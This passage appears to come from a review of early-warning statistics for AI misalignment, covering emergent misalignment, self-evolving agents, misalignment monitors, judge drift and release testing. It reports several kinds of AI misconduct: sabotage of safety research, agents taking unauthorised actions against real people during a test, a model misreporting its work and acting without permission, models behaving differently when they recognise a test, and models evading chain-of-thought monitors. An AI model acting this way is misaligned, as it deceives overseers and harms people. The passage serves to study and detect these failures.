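The review also suggests a way to identify false warnings caused by better instruments. A more accurate satellite sensor reduces measurement error, which lowers variance and raises autocorrelation, whereas critical slowing down should raise both. In the earlier example of a misbehaviour monitor that becomes perfectly accurate, autocorrelation would double and variance would halve. Developers could use this difference to recognise a false warning caused by an upgrade, as long as recovery isn't also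 slowing.

Critics can accept all three explanations and still reject the methods as practical tools, because users can't know beforehand whether the conditions hold. O'Brien's team identified critical transitions using data from both before and after the shift. Gsell's team needed to understand each lake's mechanism to choose the variables. A theoretical analysis can show which species should respond first, but only with a calibrated model of the lake, which many managers don't have.

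This undermines the main attraction of the indicators, which was that they would work without such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether someone who has to build a detailed model to adjust a warning system would learn more from the model itself. Dakos and colleagues instead recommend combining general indicators with ones designed for the system. That seems reasonable for lakes, where ecologists have decades of experience and can experiment, but an AI developer would have much less evidence to work from.

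Measuring resilience is a more modest goal, but it makes the claims harder to test. If a hive's indicators rise and the colony survives, a defender can say that the colony lost resilience but was lucky. Proverbio and colleagues considered this interpretation and set it aside, because every colony becomes more fragile as winter approaches and the indicators don't show how fragile, or for how long. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful about newer stability measures, which estimate how strongly the parts of a system affect one another without assuming that a critical transition is coming. One such measure correctly identified vulnerable periods in fish communities.

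Resilience indicators may be most useful for comparing similar systems at the same time. Dakos and colleagues describe maps that rank ecosystems by estimated resilience, so that managers can decide where to look first without predicting when any of them will collapse. A developer running dozens of similar automated projects could rank them by how long agents and reviewers take to correct planted faults, and inspect the slowest ones. A wrong ranking would waste some of the reviewers' time, which is much less harmful than a needless pause in research. But the developer could not use the ranking to find a weakness shared by every project, such as a flaw in the model they all used.

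## Experiments on AI models during training

Experiments on AI models resemble automated research more closely than studies of lakes or beehives do, and they produce far more data. Training takes thousands of small steps, and researchers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after any of them. In some experiments the model's behaviour changes abruptly, so researchers can check whether a measurement shifted before the change or only helped to locate it afterwards.

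### Grokking and other abrupt changes in small networks

In 2022 Power and colleagues described an effect called grokking. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks soon memorised their training examples but kept failing on new ones. Much later, they abruptly began to get the new ones right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews later work which found that the circuits that carry out the correct method formed gradually, while accuracy on new examples stayed flat.

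Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looked for the earliest internal sign of grokking by attaching a passive clustering model to the network. This model tries to sort the network's internal states into groups, and at first all the groups sit in the same place. In theory, that arrangement becomes unstable at a bifurcation, when the precision of the groups, β, exceeds

β_c = 1/λ

where λ is the variance of the internal states in the direction in which they vary most. The ratio β/β_c can be calculated without knowing any correct answers. The table gives averages over three runs for different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights a little at each step.

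| Weight decay | Ratio passes 1 | Network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Step 37 | Step 8,900 |
| 0.3 | Step 36 | Step 38,150 |
| 0 | Step 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |

The internal change came thousands of steps before the behavioural one, but it would make a poor alarm. The ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs, including the three that never generalised, so the crossing does not separate the two groups at all. Most of the forecasting power comes from the weight decay, which the researcher sets before training starts. (The three failures may also be less final than they look, because runs with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to generalise.)

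If Yang's account is right, any critical slowing down would happen in the first few dozen steps, and the long plateau would be a slow departure from a state that had already become unstable. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel instead model grokking as a jump between two competing stable states. A small disturbance during the plateau should grow in Yang's model, but in theirs it should fade as long as the memorising state remains stable.

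Hong and Hong looked for abrupt changes in ordinary language learning. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length of its words, how many were real, and how far the word statistics departed from a random pattern. Several of these measures jumped together when the output changed from fragments to coherent words, although the training loss, the usual measure of error, showed no obvious break. The jumps marked when the change happened but gave no advance warning of it.

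Some of the abruptness may also come from scoring whole words as right or wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued that all-or-nothing scores can make smooth progress look sudden. For example, a five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are. A model that gets each letter right 60% of the time, independently, will get about 8% of such words right. At 90% per letter, it will get about 59%. Hong and Hong answer that several of their measures are continuous, but most of those still depend on the words the model produces.

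### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

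This is a better test case than grokking because the change is harmful and researchers can trigger it at will. Early results suggested that the change was abrupt and that an internal signal preceded it. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition, and Arnold and Lörch studied its timing with order parameters, quantities that characterise a system's state, as magnetisation does for a magnet. Their order parameters were plain-English descriptions of behaviour that a language model scored. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the model's weights.

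That lead does not seem dependable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried the reverse order. They saved a checkpoint every five steps, and at every 25th checkpoint they scored 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The gradient norm had no clear spike that matched the change in behaviour.

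The team also measured whether the added weights were moving in a straight line or turning back during training. This signal had a peak near step 200, which also did not match the rise in misaligned answers. Its oscillations grew from one training phase to the next, which looks like the rising variance that ecologists search for. But they occurred whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so they would have caused false alarms during recovery.

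### A monitor that detects misalignment but rarely forecasts it

*Trait-space Monitoring* provides the most thorough test of timing. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, worked with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the team gives the model instructions that express or contradict a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking. The average difference in its internal activity gives a direction for that trait. They do this for seven traits.
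2. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the model's activity has moved along each direction.
3. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, converts these seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. But the alarm came before the behaviour crossed 6% in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps.

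The AUC can be this high without any advance warning because 217 of the 468 checkpoints were already dangerous. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a short advance warning could have gone unnoticed. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so some might count as early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run full behavioural tests.

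They also checked that the monitor was not simply detecting any large change. They trained models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama 3.1, the safe training moved the internal measures 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. A monitor that tracked only the size of the movement would have had much more trouble distinguishing the safe training from the dangerous training.

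Calibration is the main obstacle to using such a monitor for loss of control. When the team removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets from the calibration data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the team recalibrated it on that model. And it failed on models that were misaligned from the start, which is a serious problem if each model inherits some of its predecessor's faults.

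Wang and colleagues found a signal that appeared at a lower share of bad training data than misbehaviour did. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and identified one feature they called a "toxic persona". They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. At 5% bad data, the feature was clearly more active, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

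Like the yeast experiment, this one compared systems at different distances from a threshold, so it doesn't show how many training steps of warning a developer would get. Another limitation is that the team chose the feature because it controlled misalignment in models they already knew to be misaligned. More encouragingly, the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

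*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is better described as a pattern of changes in separate behaviours than as a single rate. Deception increased consistently across the models tested, while other changes varied. A developer who tracked only an overall rate could therefore date the transition too late, or miss it, if the first behaviour to change made up a small part of the total.

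### Repeated rounds of self-improvement

In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers supplied the harmful data. A self-evolving agent instead learns from its own outputs, memories or tools, which is closer to a self-improvement cycle. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this process "misevolution" when it leads to unintended harm.

For 200 training steps, two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered safely. That share fell in both models. The decline looks gradual in the published curves, but they are smoothed, which can make a sudden drop look gradual.

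For three rounds, the same team let a coding agent summarise lessons from its past work. The underlying model did not change, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They tested the agent only before and after the three rounds, so the fall could have been steady or happened in one round. In a third experiment, they followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. With ten queries, the measured rate can move only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for studying small fluctuations.

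*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe in high-stakes situations even when all their stored experience came from harmless tasks.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) claim in *Alignment Tipping Process* that such changes are abrupt. Their agents solved maths problems and could use a coding tool, which took more resources but helped with hard problems. The agents learned from repeated success on easy problems to stop using the tool. The table gives the share of hard problems on which they used it. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training to encourage tool use, by methods called DPO and GRPO.

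| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 53% | 38% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 59% | 45% | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 41% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% |

Han and colleagues describe a phase transition, with the biggest drop in the Qwen models between rounds 2 and 3. In their table, however, the biggest drop comes earlier in all three Qwen models, and the overall decline is fairly steady. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems. If that was the test size, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about five or six percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a smooth decline from a small jump. Avoiding a tool is also only a stand-in for unsafe behaviour.

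Their other experiment gives better evidence of a tipping point. Eight agents chose whether to collude, and colluding benefited them only if enough of them joined in. Over three rounds, early successes encouraged more collusion when two or four colluders were enough, and early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. A system with two self-reinforcing states should behave this way, but three rounds are too few to look for slowing recovery.

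A steady decline in safety can be dangerous even without a tipping point. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1% per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61. This figure comes from arithmetic, not an experiment, but a developer who compares each generation only with the previous one could easily miss such a decline. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the developer tests each generation on 1,000 of them. The refusal rate first falls by 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of a comparison between two generations. After ten generations, the rate is 8.6 points below a baseline fixed at the first model, a difference of more than five standard errors.

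Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose model became less safe as it learned from its own answers, also used a gradient-based search to find harmless prompts that had this effect. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), however, found that traits rarely grew stronger in chains of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. Traits could grow stronger under preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, but not if the researchers reset the model at each cycle. The inherited fraction in the earlier toy model would therefore depend on the training method, and a developer could sometimes keep it down by starting each cycle from a clean copy.

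One experiment did produce a sudden failure. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fixed language models to repeatedly rewrite an agent's code to make it cheaper to run. The agent had to check that it had permission before each protected action. Some of the rewritten agents saved money by reusing an earlier permission until its version number changed. They passed every test until the researchers added a rule that let permission lapse without changing the number.

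After that change, 22 of 24 programs rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, while the original program still worked. Slowing recovery could not have appeared in their past results, because the programs had been working correctly and the cause of the failure was external. The failure then persisted for a reason unrelated to the code. In a larger experiment, a system that chose programs by their old test scores kept running unsafe ones in 22 of 48 histories, although a correct alternative was always available. Updating the scores removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but three programs still failed independent tests.

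These studies were designed to show that safety can decline, not to test whether variance or recovery time changes beforehand. The cause of the decline is also sometimes uncertain. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work on misevolution for not separating the effects of self-evolution from chance. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers need to examine the intermediate states, and that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that one inherited them from another. A comparison agent that does the same tasks without learning from them would help identify the cause, much as the untreated lake did.

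### Tipping within one conversation

Physicists have also tried to predict sudden changes within a single chat. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a study by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, published in *Patterns* on October 8, 2026. They found that the order of a user's prompts can tip certain chatbots from helpful to harmful answers. Their formula tracks an internal "compass needle" to predict the tipping point before the harmful output appears.

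This is much closer to a forecast than most of the training results, but only on the timescale of a single conversation, during which the text changes while the model's weights stay fixed. A new chat normally starts afresh, whereas a fault can carry over from one self-improvement cycle to the next. Researchers can also repeat the same conversation thousands of times to measure the formula's false alarm rate, which nobody can do with a company's research programme. This difference in timescale is smaller when an agent stores memories between sessions, because a bad turn in one conversation can then affect later ones.

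### Measuring recovery by disturbing copies

AI researchers can measure how a model recovers from a disturbance by copying it exactly, disturbing one copy, and giving both the same further training. Using the same training removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose each copy returns to its steady state at rate k and both receive the same random shocks. The shocks cancel out in the difference between the copies, so the gap shrinks at rate k. Researchers can therefore estimate k from a single pair, without the long record of natural fluctuations that ecologists usually have to rely on because they cannot make an identical copy of a lake.

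Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, tested how two kinds of image classifier respond to small changes in their weights during training. They trained identical pairs on the same data in the same order, and changed the weights of one copy by about one part in ten million. If they made the change early in training, the copies grew apart and later disagreed about many images, but after a certain point the copies stayed close. For one network, that point came at about step 2,500. The experiment shows that researchers can measure a change in stability directly, but it isn't an example of slowing before a harmful shift, because the networks became more stable over time.

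Work on "elasticity" applies a similar idea to alignment. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuned language models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This tendency is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. Fast recovery is therefore not always good, because a model whose steady state is its pretrained behaviour loses its safety training as it recovers. A recovery test has to establish what the model returns to, as well as how fast.

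The result also depends on how researchers help the model recover. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. Its misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. In their first experiments, Rao and colleagues saw even faster recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then resisted a second attempt to misalign it, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

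Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing recovery across generations. They gave the same 42 failed programs to different editing models and varied which version the model rewrote. Rewriting the original program restored safety more often than repairing the failed one, although the benefit depended on the editing model. When every proposed repair failed its tests, a rule of keeping the current program left the unsafe code running, whereas a rule of reverting to the original restored safety every time. In automated research, a company's rules for accepting changes could similarly slow recovery, even if the models themselves were no harder to correct.

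The planted-quirk test suggested earlier would measure recovery across self-improvement cycles. It would need four steps:

1. Copy the current model and plant a small, harmless quirk in one copy, so that it appears in 12% of answers instead of 2%.
2. Let each copy help to build a successor, with the same data, tasks and amount of human correction.
3. Measure the quirk in both successors with the same prompts.
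4. Repeat the test with the same kind of quirk in every cycle, and check whether a growing share survives.

If the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5, half of the quirk has survived. With 10,000 prompts per model, the standard error of that share would be about 0.03, or about 0.05 if 9 points remained. Extra prompts make the estimate more precise because each test measures inheritance within one cycle. In principle, two tests could detect a rise in the surviving share from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas passive observation in the earlier example needed at least 92 cycles.

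Training noise would make the real test harder. If developers trained both successors from scratch, each would pass through the early phase in which Zhou and colleagues saw tiny differences grow, so the random errors would no longer cancel. If these errors had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in each successor, the gap between the two would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, and developers would need 18 pairs to reduce that error to 1 point. Training that many pairs would be extremely expensive with the largest models, and smaller, affordable models might inherit faults differently.

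The developer would also have to test several quirks, because a model could lose one quickly and keep another. Since the developer can't copy its reviewers as it can its models, it would have to use either the same reviewers for both successors or separate teams. If the same reviewers found the quirk in one successor, they would know to look for it in the other. Separate teams would avoid this, but differences in their skill would add noise to the result.

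## Monitoring AI models in use and from one release to the next

A model in use is much easier to monitor than a chain of successive models. Its weights stay fixed between updates, and it can produce thousands of records a day, enough for a sequential test. But people can't read all those records, so another AI model usually scores them. An update to the scoring model can look just like a change in the model being monitored.

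### Three detectors on the same stream

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three ways of detecting a change in the scoring model, or judge. Li had the judge score items that people had already scored, at regular intervals, and tracked the gap between the human and judge scores. Each stream had 1,200 positions, with a check at every fifth one, and any change in the judge came at position 300. The change was from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for 60 streams per case on two collections of text.

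| Detector | False alarms: assistant answers | False alarms: summaries | Change caught: assistant answers | Change caught: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, is an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after every new observation. On the assistant answers, it went off in all 60 streams with a change, but in 16 of them it went off before the change. If a developer thought beforehand that a change was 5% likely, an alarm from this test would raise that probability to less than 7%. An alarm from the e-process would raise it to about 60%, or to about 35% if its false alarm rate were 10%, the most its guarantee allows.

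The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. Li set its threshold on 60 other unchanged streams so that no more than 10% of them would cause an alarm. Its false alarm rate stayed within that limit, but on the assistant answers it detected the subtle change no more often than it raised false alarms. It detected larger changes more often. Other settings might have improved its results, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the repeated z-test than against classical methods in general.

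### Telling a changed model from a changed judge

Li calls the human-scored items anchors. The items and their human scores stay fixed, so if the gap between the human and judge scores shifts, the judge must have changed. Suppose a model's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the judge has also become 0.10 stricter on the anchors, the model is probably as good as before. If the judge's scores on the anchors have stayed the same, the cause must be the model or the tasks it is given.

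Li runs one e-process on the model's scores and another on the anchors. When the first raises an alarm, the system waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. If the second has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the system attributes the first alarm to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes it to the model.

This works only if the anchors reveal a change in the judge quickly enough. In one experiment, Li made the judge much harsher. With 200 anchors and a check at every fifth position, the system did not attribute the change to the model in any of 60 streams of assistant answers. With 50 anchors and a check at every twentieth position, it wrongly did so in 48 of the 60. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, lengthening the guard window from 50 items to 300 reduced the wrong verdicts from 29 to 10 out of 120.

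If the model and the judge change at the same time, the system identifies the judge as the cause. Li designed it this way because scores from a changed judge can't be trusted, but it means an update to the judge can hide a real deterioration in the model. A developer would create this problem by making its newest model the judge on the day it released that model.

Averaging across topics or tasks can also hide a deterioration. Li simulated a drop in quality that affected only one topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics did not detect it at any of the sampling rates tried. If agents misbehaved 1% of the time in each of 20 equally common kinds of task, and that rate doubled in one kind, the overall rate would rise only to 1.05%. Separate monitors for each kind of task would detect the increase sooner, but each would need a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms down.

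### Detectors tuned on another model

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether monitors could warn that a model was losing track of a long conversation. Three models had to keep a running record, such as the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder.

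A live monitor usually has no access to the right answers, so Şenol also tracked signals that don't require them. With GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed. The model was consistently reasoning from the same wrong record. An analyst waiting for more erratic behaviour as a warning would have seen the opposite, as with the populations whose variance fell before extinction.

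The collapse also began on the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. To test the detectors under better conditions, Şenol gave the models an exact summary of the current record at each turn. This prevented the collapse and left scheduled increases or decreases in difficulty as the only changes. Şenol developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

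The detection methods worked badly. CUSUM, applied to recent accuracy, detected the change in 6 of the 18 dialogues whose difficulty changed with Llama, and in 1 of 18 with Gemma. A threshold rule based on logical coherence raised an alarm in 11 of those 18 dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised one in 6 (Llama) and 3 (Gemma) of the 12 dialogues whose difficulty never changed. For Llama, that is a hit rate of 61% and a false alarm rate of 50%.

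The monitor's design caused some of the failure. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored another 20 values, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. In a later analysis without this delay, CUSUM caught 14 and 15 of the 18 changes. But it also raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanged dialogues, using a threshold that had produced none with GPT-4o-mini. It also still needed the right answers to track accuracy. The version based on coherence didn't need them, but in the two new models its alarm came before the accuracy alarm in only one of the nine dialogues where both went off.

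A single conversation is also a very small sample. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest drop that a 20-turn average can reliably detect when checked once is about 24 percentage points. Checking the average on each of the last 67 turns, with the same overall false alarm rate, raises that to 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers it to 9. An AI developer can pool thousands of sessions, so sample size would be less of a problem than finding settings that still work on the next model.

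A monitor can be miscalibrated even when the model stays the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated a monitor that compares the average of an agent's last 100 reasoning records with the average of 500 reference records. They first set the threshold by comparing two halves of the reference set, each with 250 records. About 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk group set off an alarm meant to go off for 5%, because an average of 100 records is noisier than an average of 250. Setting the threshold with resampled groups of 500 and 100 records solved the problem. The records were random vectors, so the simulation shows only that the arithmetic works.

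### Noticing that a model has been swapped

Users sometimes don't know that a model has changed, because the company that provides it through an interface can replace or modify it without telling them. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, infrastructure faults degraded up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody identified them for weeks.

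Their own method finds prompts for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words:

1. They send many very short prompts, three times each, at the setting where the model should always choose its most probable word.
2. They keep five prompts that produce more than one answer. For these, two words are practically tied, and rounding or small differences in the hardware decide between them.
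3. They send each of the five prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
4. At each later check they send each prompt three more times and compare the answers with the record.

Even a tiny change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. Three answers to a perfectly tied prompt will still all match a quarter of the time by chance, so the method averages over several prompts.

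On open models that the researchers had modified themselves, this gave an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The next best method that used only the model's answers reached 0.61 at that price. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and flagged eight apparent lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider had redirected users to a different model, and another entry may explain two more. Nobody knows whether the rest were real, so the false alarm rate in live use is unknown.

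A detector like this is useful for showing when an old baseline no longer applies, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. It could also reveal that AI agents had altered or replaced a model without permission, as long as those agents didn't control the detector.

### How many comparable points there are across releases

There is little data for comparing one release with the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly checked whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case in four models, three of which UK AISI names as Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. Later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 found no spontaneous sabotage either.

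The table combines these results with another AISI measure and with what OpenAI and the press have reported about the Astra models.

| Measure | Models, in order | Result | Comparable points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous sabotage of safety research | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 Preview, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | None found | At most 5, all zero |
| Continuing sabotage already under way | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Rate roughly doubled | 2 |
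| Keeping to restrictions and permissions | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra | Better, then worse | At most 3, with no common scale |

A series of five zeros has no variance or autocorrelation to measure. It shows only that the rate is below what the tests can detect. For example, a model that does something in none of 300 independent runs could still do it as often as 1% of the time.

The zero rates of spontaneous sabotage may not be comparable across models. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety research substantially less often than earlier models. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the later models probably had more opportunities. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, a clear increase that a developer tracking only spontaneous sabotage would have missed.

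The OpenAI series is harder to interpret because so much else changed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI also found it significantly more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. But OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training and raised its alignment thresholds after the July incident. It had also expanded its monitoring and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect one-off changes in training rather than a continuing trend.

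UK AISI has a longer series on cheating in cybersecurity tests. Every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal here, as well as raw ability. It revised its cheating detector several times and treats the rates as lower bounds. A better detector will find more cheating in a new model even if behaviour hasn't changed, so a fair comparison requires running the new detector on the old transcripts too.

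### Why each release resets the baseline

The baseline describes how a single release normally varies. A new release is a different system, so its behavior will likely differ somewhat from the old baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore propose suspending an agent whenever its underlying model changes and discarding the old baseline. The agent would resume only after it had passed its tests again and those tests had produced a new baseline.

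Rebuilding the baseline at each release makes a slow deterioration look normal. Şenol's dialogues had a similar flaw, because the decline had already begun when the reference period started. With a new release every three months, two weeks of fresh measurement would also take up about 15% of each model's time in use.

A developer therefore needs a second baseline that stays fixed from one release to the next. But it is hard to know how large a difference between releases is normal. With five past releases, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming the values follow a bell curve. A jump that looks like three standard deviations could be only about one. Until there are many more releases, developers can't reliably calculate how much misbehaviour is unusual, so they will have to decide how much is acceptable.

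### A model that failed its release tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*), the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pressing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

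The tests detected a real deterioration before the public could use the model. They did not need a long series of measurements, because OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and with a required standard. However, the model already existed, so the tests detected the deterioration only after it had happened.

Shelving a model also removes its score from the public record, which can make that record misleading. Suppose misbehaviour scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a developer shelves any model that scores above 1. It will shelve 16% of its models, and the rest will average −0.29. If the standard deviation then doubles while the mean stays the same, the developer will shelve 31%, and the released models will average −1.02. Models would appear to be getting safer when training had only become less predictable, so a useful record has to include the scores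 of shelved models.

### An incident during testing, and why a falling rate is ambiguous

The other case began by accident, when UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test on July 28, 2026, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's finding that, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

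If UK AISI gave newer models the same challenge and they attacked less often, that could be a real improvement, or the models could be behaving well only because they recognise a test. UK AISI says it can't rule out the second explanation in its sabotage tests.

A model that believes it is being tested could also behave worse, because it may see no reason to spare targets it thinks are imaginary. Anthropic describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

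The next table shows how much this matters in an example with two models. Both attack in 10% of the runs they believe are real, but the older model believes 20% of runs are tests, and the newer one believes 60% are.

| Effect of believing that a run is a test | Measured rate, older model | Measured rate, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The model never attacks | 8% | 4% |
| No effect | 10% | 10% |
| The model attacks three times as often | 14% | 22% |

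The measured rate halves in the first row and rises in the last, even though the two models would behave the same in real use.

Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If each model in the first row of the example mentioned only half of the tests it recognised, the measured rates among the remaining runs would be 8.9% and 5.7%, which would still look like an improvement. Souly and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 Preview brought up testing unprompted slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. How often a model mentions a test is therefore an unreliable measure of how often it recognises one.

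### What the statistics assume about the system

Sequential tests assume that measuring a system doesn't change it. This was reasonable for Paul Lake, where algae grew the same whether or not anyone took a sample. If a model behaves better in evaluations than in real use, the false alarm guarantee still holds, because it applies to the rate measured in the evaluations. But the sequential test may no longer detect the change that matters. A CUSUM would keep falling back to zero while misbehaviour in real use increased.

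Monitoring real work avoids artificial test scenarios, but a model may still know that a monitor is reading its output. eWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions, but also better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. It can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of sessions and the monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. The rate of flagged sessions then falls from 1.8% to 1.2%, even though the model behaves no better. Developers can estimate the catch rate with planted cases and correct for it, but a model hiding something on its own initiative may be harder to catch than one acting on instructions.

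UK AISI also raises the possibility that a sophisticated model would commit sabotage only when confident of success. More test runs wouldn't reveal this unless some gave the model what looked like a safe opportunity to do so.

### A design that developers could use now

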